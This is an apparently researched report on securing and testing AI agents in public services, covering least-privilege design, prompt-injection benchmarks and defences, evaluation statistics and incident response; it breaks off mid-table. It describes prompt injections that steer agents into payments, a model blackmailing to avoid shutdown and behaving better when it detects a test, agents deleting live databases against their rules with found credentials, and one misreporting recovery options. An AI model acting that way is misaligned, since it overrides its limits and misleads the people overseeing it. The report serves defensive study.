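The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained both pieces of advice after an update in September.

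The agencies don't define "low-risk", and much of their other advice would be unnecessary if everyone took the restriction to low-risk tasks literally. For example, they recommend both human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions. They also conclude that organisations should deploy agents gradually, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, which makes low-risk work a starting point rather than the limit set in the original sentence. In July, ASD (2026) similarly advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

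A benefits office could reasonably follow the gradual version. It might begin with an agent that answers staff questions about published rules, and give it access to payslips only after months of testing. Taken literally, the agencies' advice is against that second step, so the accountable owner should record the reason for taking it. The agencies advise caution because security practices, tests and standards for agents are immature, and they say organisations should expect unexpected behaviour until these improve. The case for going further therefore depends on how well the available defences work.

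### How a minor tool gains the power to approve payments

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To make the process smoother, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The tool has little power of its own, but the attacker can use it to send requests that make the agent alter contracts and approve payments with its full permissions. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

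The agent has become a confused deputy, a term the programmer Norm Hardy introduced in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

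An agent is easier to trick than a compiler because it accepts requests in ordinary language, and anything it reads can contain such requests. Making the model better at rejecting suspicious requests helps somewhat, but the agencies put more weight on limiting the agent's access so that it can do little harm if it is tricked.

### What a payment request has to get past

Suppose the benefits agent submits a request to release $900 to the man claiming help with his rent. If the office follows the agencies' advice, the request has to pass several checks in software that the model can't change.

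The payment system must be able to identify the agent making a request. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic key, and listing it in a register with its approved role. The agent's software signs the request with the key. The payment system verifies the signature and refuses any agent missing from the register. Many organisations let the agent use an employee's account as a shortcut. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this destroys accountability. If the agent logs in as a clerk, the record shows that the clerk made the payment, and she may have trouble proving otherwise.

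The signature proves who the agent is, while a token typically establishes what it may do. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A stolen token that opens the whole database for a year exposes everyone's records for up to a year, whereas one that opens a single claim for ten minutes exposes only that claim until it expires. The agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and separate credentials for high-impact actions, which the agent receives only when it needs them. The office can also tie a token to the agent's private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

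Even a fresh token can be out of date, because the agent may get permission to pay at 11:55 and the man may withdraw his claim at 11:58. The agencies want a central policy service to decide on every request as it arrives, instead of relying on an earlier approval. In another of their hypothetical cases, a customer support agent keeps using stored approvals after an attacker has compromised a scheduling component. The attacker uses those approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking every request would have made this harder. It also means that payments depend on the policy service, so the office should expect them to stop if the service fails.

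The policy service should also check who the agent is acting for. The agencies describe a malicious insider who asks a software update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not. To prevent this, the policy service can require both the agent and the person making the request to have permission for an action.

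Benefit claims need a variation on this rule, because the claimant can't authorise a payment either. His application can authorise the agent to open his record, but only the office can authorise payment. The payment system could require a decision signed electronically by a clerk and check that the name, amount and account match it. If hidden text in a payslip then made the agent request a payment, the system would refuse it without that signed decision.

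An allowlist names the tools and destinations an agent may use and blocks everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden tools and destinations, which fails whenever an attacker finds one that nobody thought to forbid. The office can also narrow the tools themselves. Instead of a general payment tool, the agent could have a function that pays the approved award to the account on file and has no field for another account number. The agencies warn that an outdated allowlist can leave an agent with access it shouldn't have, so someone has to maintain it.

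Separating the agents also limits how far an attack can spread. The agencies suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. In the benefits office, a reading agent could open the payslips in an isolated environment with no route to the payment system. It would pass on only the income, the dates and the employer's registration number. Fields that accept only digits would block an instruction hidden in a payslip, but they wouldn't block a false income.

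A few requests should still go to a person after passing every automatic check. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until someone reviews it. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Clerks who face many prompts tend to approve them out of habit, and NIST notes that attackers already exploit this by flooding employees with login prompts until one of them approves. So the automatic checks should settle as many requests as possible before any reach a clerk.

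### The benefits agent before and after

The office in the example starts with one agent that has whatever access was quickest to set up. It then splits the agent in two and cuts back the permissions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Uses a clerk's account | A reading agent and a payment agent, each with its own identity |
| Credential | One key, valid for a year | A new token for each claim, valid for ten minutes |
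| Claimants' records | Reads and changes all of them | Reads only the record for the open claim |
| Uploaded documents | Opened by the agent that makes payments | Opened only by the reading agent, which passes on fixed fields |
| Letters | Sends any text to anyone | Drafts them; a clerk sends them |
| Addresses | Changes any address | Proposes a change; a clerk makes it after the claimant confirms through his old contact details |
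| Payments | Any amount to any account | The award in a clerk's signed decision, up to $2,000, to the account on file |
| Internet and other tools | Unrestricted | Only the tools on the allowlist |
| Logs | Can edit and delete them | Separate software writes them; neither agent can change them |
| Own permissions | Can create helper agents with the same access | Cannot add permissions or create helpers |

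Under the old permissions, hostile text in one payslip could expose every claimant's record and send money to a stranger. Now the text reaches only the reading agent, which can see one claim and has nowhere to send it. Even if that agent follows the attacker's instructions completely, the worst it can do is return a false income. That could still cost the man his rent support or overpay him, so the office needs a clerk to compare the figure with the payslip.

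This is stricter than Canada's advice to start with permission only to view and draft, because it also limits which records the agent can view. It also costs more to build, because the office needs a register, a policy service, a second agent and a payment system that can read signed decisions. An old benefits system may support none of these.

### Can the model simply learn to resist?

If models reliably ignored hostile instructions, the office could skip much of this work. Researchers test whether they do by giving an agent an ordinary task and hiding an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. The best-known set of tests, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, software checks whether the agent completed the user's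 task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 69% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. The strongest attack succeeded in roughly half of the test cases. Adding a detector that scanned incoming text for hostile instructions cut successful attacks to 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only about 41% of its tasks even when nobody attacked it.

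A simpler defence worked better. Before starting, the model chose the tools it expected to need, and the software removed the rest. Attacks then succeeded in about 7% of cases, and the model completed no fewer tasks. The defence worked because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the cases, though, the user's task needed the same tools as the attack, so removing the others couldn't help. A benefits agent that both reads payslips and releases payments has this problem.

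GPT-4o is now old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting lesson is that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks developed for the model succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once, as an attacker could do by uploading 25 payslips to the benefits office, raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

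Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used careful prompts, extra training, filters or secret markers, so they all depended on a model resisting or recognising hostile text. An office can still use such defences to stop careless attackers, but a filter's good score on a public test isn't enough reason to give an agent a payment credential.

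### Restricting the agent whatever it reads

Other defences limit what hostile text can do when it fools the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request but none of the outside documents, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from the documents but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks the data against security policies before every tool call.

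For the rent claim, the first model might write a program that reads the income from the payslip, calculates the award, waits for a clerk's decision and pays the account on file. The second model then reads the payslip. A hidden instruction in the payslip to pay a different account can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without access to the payslip. The interpreter also labels everything from the payslip as untrusted, and a policy can block any account number with that label from reaching the payment tool.

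CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. The guarantee covers how instructions and data flow under the chosen policies, so a badly written policy can still allow a harmful payment. It also doesn't cover whether the data is true, so if a forged payslip gives the man's income as $300 instead of $3,000, CaMeL will still use the false figure.

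Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), keeps the ordinary agent and puts a rule checker in front of its tools. Developers write rules about each tool and the values it may receive, such as "pay only accounts on this list". Software allows or blocks each call according to the rules, without using the model. In the original tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. In a revised version of the paper, the researchers reported a rate of zero. A language model can also write the rules for each task, which saves developers work but makes the protection depend partly on a model again.

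Most agencies would find Progent easier to adopt because they could add it to an existing agent. CaMeL gives stronger protection against data from one place ending up in another, which matters when an agent handles thousands of people's records. Neither result comes from a government system, and attackers with time to study an agency's rules might find gaps that AgentDojo doesn't test for.

### The price in unfinished work

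With CaMeL, the agent completed seven fewer tasks in every hundred. If the benefits office had the same loss, 700 more claims a week would go to clerks. At 20 minutes each, they would take 233 hours, the work of almost six full-time staff. The detector in the AgentDojo experiment reduced completed tasks by about 28 in every hundred, which would send clerks 2,800 more claims a week, the work of more than 23 full-time staff.

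These figures only give a sense of scale. In many of the tasks that CaMeL fails, the agent's next step depends on something it has to read first, such as "carry out the requests in this email". Rent claims mostly follow a known procedure, so the office might lose fewer than 700, though it might lose more if many claimants send unusual documents. CaMeL also processed almost three times as much text as an ordinary agent, which raises the cost of each claim, but the extra cost is probably small compared with that of a clerk's time.

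The objection that tight access defeats the purpose of an agent is stronger for open-ended work. People buy agents because they can work through messy problems. If an official asks one to find out why a payment went missing, nobody can list in advance every system it will need to search. An agent that stops whenever it lacks access is slower than a colleague who already has it, and staff under pressure will be tempted to give the agent access to everything. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the problems began when the organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction.

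Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy material, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The agent looking for the missing payment could search internal records widely if it could neither read outside documents nor change anything. The original benefits agent had all three properties. Dividing it in two helps only if the office also controls what the reading agent passes on, because a false or hostile value can carry the attack to the other agent.

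For routine claims, not knowing in advance what an agent will need is a weak argument for broad access, because the office can find out. It can run the agent on old claims, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. After launch, it can count the requests that the policy service refuses. Suppose 600 claims a week stop because the agent can't email landlords to confirm the rent. The office can fix this without giving the agent an email account, by adding a tool that sends a fixed question to the landlord named in the lease once a clerk has confirmed the address. The agencies similarly recommend expanding an agent's access gradually and reducing it after failures.

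Tight permissions also work only if the systems behind them enforce their own rules. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had modified an Australian gym's booking system, without approval, so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. ASD (2026) treated this as an example of an agent achieving its goal in a way the user hadn't intended. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The benefits office would therefore have to secure its old databases as well as the agent.

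### Filling the gaps in standards

An agency can build much of this with existing technology. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own verifiable identities. Limiting access is harder when agents call other agents. If the claims agent calls a document agent, which then calls an outside translation service, each should receive less authority than the one before. Several specifications for passing on reduced authority are still in development.

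Identifying a citizen's own agent is even harder. If the man asks a personal AI assistant to apply for rent support, the office doesn't control the assistant's identity and may not be able to tell it apart from him, especially if he has given it his password. The Australian Taxation Office's chief information officer described the same obstacle when he discussed personal tax agents. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

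NIST is working on these problems through several projects. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how organisations can apply identity standards to agents. The same month, CAISI launched NIST's broader *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promising voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent identity and security tests. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and ways to limit them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

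The control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 could affect US agencies more directly. Federal agencies already choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular technology. Two of the five proposed overlays cover AI agents, one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. With these overlays, a security officer could assess an agent through the agency's existing process instead of persuading managers to follow separate voluntary advice.

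British and Australian agencies have issued more practical advice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre considers an agent not ready to deploy if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain it. According to DIGIT, the NCSC also wants a person to be accountable for an agent's access before anyone connects it to real systems or data. The head of housing claims would then be accountable for the permission table as well as for the agent's mistakes.

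After several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the NCSC added interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and said formal guidance would eventually replace the advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* coverage adds that organisations should be able to trace each action to a particular system or user, and to shut an agent down in an emergency. In Australia, ASD has released guidance on the agent's "harness", the software that connects the model to tools and data. Most of the benefits office's new permissions would have to take effect in the harness, which a supplier may have written.

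## United Kingdom: testing an agent before and after it reaches the public

Tight permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but an agency still needs to find out whether the agent does its job well. The United Kingdom plans to test an AI agent in stages for GOV.UK, the website where central government publishes guidance and offers many services. The agent will start by advising job seekers. So far, most of the published evidence comes from a simpler chatbot, GOV.UK Chat.

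### The plan for the agent

In August 2025 the UK government invited AI companies to help it build agents that deal with public services for people. According to its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, an agent might fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. Someone moving home could ask it to change the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and register them to vote in the right constituency.

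In January, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic had won the selection process. The first version is narrower than the government's examples. Anthropic says it will give career advice, help people find training, explain what support they can get and direct them to the right service. It will remember earlier conversations, but users can control what it keeps and can opt out. Anthropic's engineers will work with civil servants at the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central digital team, so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own.

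Most of these tasks would be level 1, "assistive", on Canada's scale of autonomy, but bad advice can still do harm. If the assistant wrongly tells a woman that a full-time course won't affect her benefits, she may enrol and lose her income.

The government calls its staged plan "Scan, Pilot, Scale". By August 2025 it had completed the scan, which consisted of user research, early prototypes and a look at the available data. In the pilot, the joint team builds a prototype over six to twelve months. If each evaluation succeeds, the government could offer the agent nationally from late 2027 as an optional service. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to move to each new stage only if the technology proved safe and reliable, but he didn't specify what error rate would count as reliable.

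Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that the pilot would probably begin later in 2026. By early December, the government did not appear to have published any results or confirmed that job seekers were using the agent. Work on agents that carry out transactions was also at an early stage. In Bartwicki's *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio*, a GDS team describes prototypes of agents that connect to government systems, and of ways for people to permit the use of their data.

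In January 2027, the government will start a separate project in the Liverpool City Region for people aged 16 to 24 who are out of work and education, or at risk of becoming so. AI will help local advisers identify who needs support, and trained professionals will always make the decisions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). The two projects could show whether job seekers do better with their own agent or with an adviser who has AI tools.

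### What the chatbot pilots found

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from published guidance and takes no actions. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, thanks to the team's work and better models. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. They often marked an answer as inaccurate because it covered only part of the question, so some of the remaining 10% were incomplete rather than false.

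Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope after GDS let it ask users what they meant. If 90% of those answers were accurate, it answered about 79 in every 100 such questions accurately. A chatbot's user can follow the link and check the guidance. If an agent acted on answers of the same quality, about one action in ten could rest on an incomplete or mistaken reading of the rules.

The satisfaction figures are less reliable. In the app pilot, 73% of people surveyed found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages appear to be based on 45 responses, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be from 59% to 84%.

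Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, partly because the newest models were more powerful but slower. People were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, so GDS is considering showing the start of an answer before the system has finished writing it. This would mean redesigning some of the safety guardrails, which might then need a new round of tests.

Employment may be a harder subject than government guidance in general. In a May evaluation by the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, language models often gave low-quality answers to questions about education and work (Gutierrez, 2026, *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data*). The result may not carry over to an assistant built around British guidance. The UK government also set October 2026 for the launch of a combined service in England (*Jobs and careers service*), and an assistant tested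 on the old services would need new tests after the launch.

### How much a perfect score proves

Before launch, the benefits office would run its agent on old claims for which specialists have worked out the correct award. US agencies already have to test high-impact uses of AI under realistic conditions. For the benefits agent, those conditions include blurred payslips, missing pages and claimants with two jobs.

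Suppose the agent gets all 300 test claims right. An agent that fails on 1% of claims would pass any one test 99% of the time, so its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Under the statistical rule of three, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be about | Wrong results in 10,000 claims a week |
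|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the office made 300 tests by changing the names on 30 payslips, it would learn little more than it would from 30 tests. A good overall result can also hide poor results for one group. If 2% of claimants receive their wages in cash, a random set of 300 claims will include about six of theirs. Even if the agent passes all six, it could still get 39% of that group's claims wrong, or almost 80 a week. The office should test more of these claims and report their results separately.

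During the pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful response, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that its guardrails stopped them all. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of similar attempts might still succeed. But attackers change their methods when they fail, which is how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated most of the published defences they tested. The total also excludes any attempts that GDS did not recognise.

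### Running the same claim eight times

An agent may give different results for the same facts because the software usually chooses a language model's words partly at random. Microsoft warns customers that agents built with its Copilot Studio can give inconsistent answers, misuse tools and drift as data and instructions change. Nava, a contractor that has worked on agents for benefits caseworkers, found that the agents handled varied forms better than fixed-rule automation did but behaved less predictably. It suggests using fixed-rule automation for entirely repetitive work.

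If an agent is right 95% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it is right on all eight runs is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The office would normally process each claim only once, but two people with identical circumstances are entitled to expect the same award. By the same calculation, if a claim has eight steps and any mistake spoils the award, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get about a third of awards wrong.

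Real failures may not be independent. One agent might have a 5% chance of failing on every claim, while another always fails on the 5% of claims with handwritten payslips and never on the rest. Both would score 95% on a single run. If each claim were run eight times, the first agent would be right every time on about 66% of claims and the second on 95%.

The office would need different remedies for these two agents. It could run each live claim twice and send the claim to a clerk if the results differ. If each result is simply right or wrong, the erratic agent's two results would differ on about 950 claims a week and both be wrong on only 25. The results from the agent that can't read handwriting would never differ, so 500 wrong results a week would go through.

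Experiments show that an agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task while its failures are still concentrated on certain tasks. For *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues simulated customers who asked an agent to change orders or bookings, and checked whether the database ended up in the right state. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts but solved fewer than 25% of the tasks eight times out of eight. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved only about 2% of them every time, so many of the failures must have been on the same tasks. Newer models do much better, but an agency still needs results from repeated runs of the agent it intends to use.

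### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The best models did far better than chance, though worse than people, and they recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

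Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, but in the same year researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found causal evidence that awareness of a test reduces covert misbehaviour.

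These experiments used older models and extreme situations, so they don't show how often a benefits agent would treat test claims differently. But they make it unwise to rely on a test set full of invented names and perfect scans. The office can avoid most of these clues by running the agent on copies of live claims, without letting it act, while clerks decide the claims as usual.

This arrangement also allows a fair comparison with staff. Where the clerk and the agent disagree, a specialist can decide which result is right without knowing who produced it. The comparison needs a lot of claims. If the agent gets 94% of 300 claims right and clerks get 92% of another 300 right, the difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. Giving both the same claims makes the comparison more precise. The office should also check who is harmed by the errors, because an agent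 can repeat one mistake across thousands of claims, while mistakes vary from clerk to clerk.

### Watching what happens to people

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) warns that technical teams concentrate on how well a product performs and often overlook its impact. The published results for GOV.UK Chat cover accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust, and some users reported that it had saved them a phone call. The results don't show whether people went on to receive the benefits they were entitled to.

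For the employment agent, the obvious outcome to measure is whether people find suitable work. The government could invite a random half of a large group to use the agent, then compare everyone invited with everyone who wasn't. This would be better than comparing users with non-users, because use is optional and people who try a new job-search tool may already be more motivated or more confident online.

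Suppose 30% of job seekers normally find work within three months and the invitation raises this to 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the government would need about 3,800 people in each half. The GOV.UK Chat app pilot had 641 users. A pilot of that size could reveal common faults in the agent but would probably miss a modest effect on employment.

Monitoring has to continue after launch, because the public will send the agent cases that the tests didn't include. The benefits office could track successful appeals, complaints, corrected payments and sudden changes in the refusal rate. Appeals alone would miss people who don't know they can challenge a decision, so the office also needs to check a random sample of finished claims. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) makes an agent's continued authorisation depend on this kind of monitoring. It also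 points out that a flaw in one model can spread to every agent that uses it. If the benefits, employment and tax agents all ran on the same model, one bad update could affect all three at once.

### Which changes need a new test?

An agent can change without anyone rewriting its code. The supplier may replace the model, a manager may reword the instructions, or parliament may amend the benefit rules. NIST advises organisations to state in their AI policies how they will test systems, how often they will monitor them and how they will manage changes.

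*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is the Urban Institute's guide for US state and local agencies. It is for teams that build agents for non-experts, including teams that assemble agents from other companies' products. Its four principles are to define a purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. Its governance advice includes change types and a review path.

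Agent Axiom, an online handbook for developers and a less authoritative source, explains that teams should sort changes so that they can choose tests according to what has changed, instead of running one universal test. It recommends formal reviews as well as tests for changes to an agent's autonomy, memory, effects on other systems or ability to send data out.

| Change | What might go wrong | Check before release |
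|---|---|---|
| A spelling correction in a letter template | Very little | A colleague reads it |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | The agent starts closing incomplete claims | Rerun the test claims, several times each |
| A new model from the supplier | Almost any behaviour could change | Rerun all tests, including attacks, then try it on a small share of claims |
| New benefit rules | The "correct" test answers are now wrong | Lawyers revise the answers, then staff rerun the tests |
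| Permission to send letters as well as draft them | Mistakes reach claimants directly | Review the design and the policy, test attacks, practise correcting a wrong letter, and get the accountable owner's approval |

When staff rerun the tests, they should compare the two versions claim by claim. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 92% might correct 4% of results but introduce errors in another 2%. In the benefits office, that would mean new errors in 200 claims a week that the old version handled correctly.

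A small initial release limits the harm from a bad update, but it takes time to show whether the update is bad. Suppose the office gives the new version 500 claims a week, and its error rate is 2% where the old one's was 1%. After a week, clerks who checked every claim would expect to find ten errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After four weeks they would expect 40 instead of 20, which is much stronger evidence. At six minutes a claim, the checks would take 50 hours a week.

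Cressman accepts that small teams may be unable to meet every goal and advises them to start with the elements most relevant to the agent's risks, record what they can't do and why, and plan to close the gaps. That is sensible for a prototype that uses invented data. But if an agent has a payment credential, recording that a test is missing doesn't protect anyone, so the office should withhold the credential until it has run the test.

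### The case for moving faster

All these stages delay services that might help people, and those who struggle with forms have to keep filling them in meanwhile. The earliest national launch is more than two years after the British government's call for partners, which is long enough for a model to become outdated before officials have finished evaluating it.

James Lowe, a former civil servant who works for Anthropic, argues in Government Transformation Magazine's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government* that the main obstacle to using agents in government is getting permission, not the technology. He notes that banks and drug companies use agents more widely, although government's data rules are not much stricter than theirs. He blames fragmented approvals, which leave officials unsure who is allowed to say yes. At the same event, Andrea Bureca of Amazon Web Services recommended starting with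 repetitive, high-volume work. Both speakers' employers sell AI services to governments, and Anthropic is building the GOV.UK agent.

The Canadian province of Alberta offers a more concrete example. In July 2026 it published the Velocity Papers, which describe how its technology ministry uses agents to write, test and secure software and to check that it complies with the rules. Cioran (2026), in *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government*, reports that this cut delivery times from months to days, a tenfold increase in speed. Alberta had found that most of its newly built applications failed basic standards for accessibility, security and quality despite documentation and oversight, so it turned thousands of pages of standards into rules that software checks throughout development.

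This is a good argument against slow approval, because the old process took months and still let faulty software through, but a weaker one against staged testing, because Alberta's agents work under constant automated tests. A programmer can also test code before anyone uses it and restore the previous version if it fails. The benefits office can't get a family's flat back by restoring earlier software, and it can't rely on an automated check to decide whether a claimant's circumstances justify a hardship payment.

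Cioran's firm, Info-Tech, advises governments on technology, and the figures come from Alberta itself. No independent evaluation appears to have confirmed the tenfold gain or compared the number of faults before and after. Cioran also expects the bottleneck to move from building software to governing it, because an institution gains nothing from applications it can't absorb or trust.

US federal technologists described a risk-averse culture to Brookings, which gives some independent support to the view that permission is an obstacle but doesn't show that the technology is ready. The Urban Institute's findings on employment questions suggest that quality was still a problem in 2026 in the field where the GOV.UK agent will start. The expected savings are also uncertain. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt*, argue that automating contact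 with citizens achieves less than departments expect and that back-office work is more promising. They are consultants, so their view is informed, but they have an interest in the question.

The evidence for staging is also thin. In the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*, a speaker named McNeese advises organisations to pilot AI in one part first, set criteria for judging it, and then adopt, refine or abandon it. This is expert advice about AI in general, and nobody seems to have compared agencies that staged their agents with agencies that didn't. The stronger reason for staging is that it limits how many people a faulty agent harms before the office notices. If the agent gets 5% of claims wrong and the office takes a week to notice, a trial on 500 claims a week harms about 25 people, while a full launch on 10,000 harms about 500.

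Officials could shorten the wait and keep the tests by agreeing in advance on the test claims, the acceptable error rates for each group of claimants and the permissions for each stage. A new model that met those limits could then move to a small live trial within days, without another round of committee meetings. The office would have to withdraw a version just as quickly if it passed every test and then began to fail in public use.

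## Stopping a running agent: a deleted database and the US incident guidance

An office that has to withdraw a failing agent may have very little time. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Car rental firms use PocketOS to manage bookings and customers. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a day after the deletion, while he was still angry with his suppliers.

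### A database deleted in nine seconds

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its instructions included explicit safety rules, such as a ban on destructive changes to the code repository unless the user requested them.

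To make the deletion, the agent searched for a credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway didn't limit tokens to particular tasks, so this one could also delete live data. Railway's system accepted the request without requiring confirmation. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion erased them too.

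Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest one it could still use. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

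Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the company already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its dashboard, so that customers could change their minds. But the agent had used the API, a direct connection between programs, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model generated it after the deletion, and it may not describe the cause. The token's permissions and the missing confirmation step explain the deletion better. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the token system and the deletion function have to enforce the limits.

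In a similar case in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. After an incident, staff should check for themselves what they can recover, because they could give up on data that still exists if they trust an agent's wrong answer.

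No clerk could have pressed a stop button in time to save PocketOS's data. The benefits office needs safeguards already in place against a single, very fast action, such as a delay before deletions take effect and backups that the agent can't access with its credentials. A stop mechanism is more useful when a fault continues, such as when an agent keeps paying the wrong people.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

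An office can stop an agent in several ways, and most of them leave something running.

| Way to stop | What it halts | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop | Its next step, if the model complies | Everything, if the model doesn't comply |
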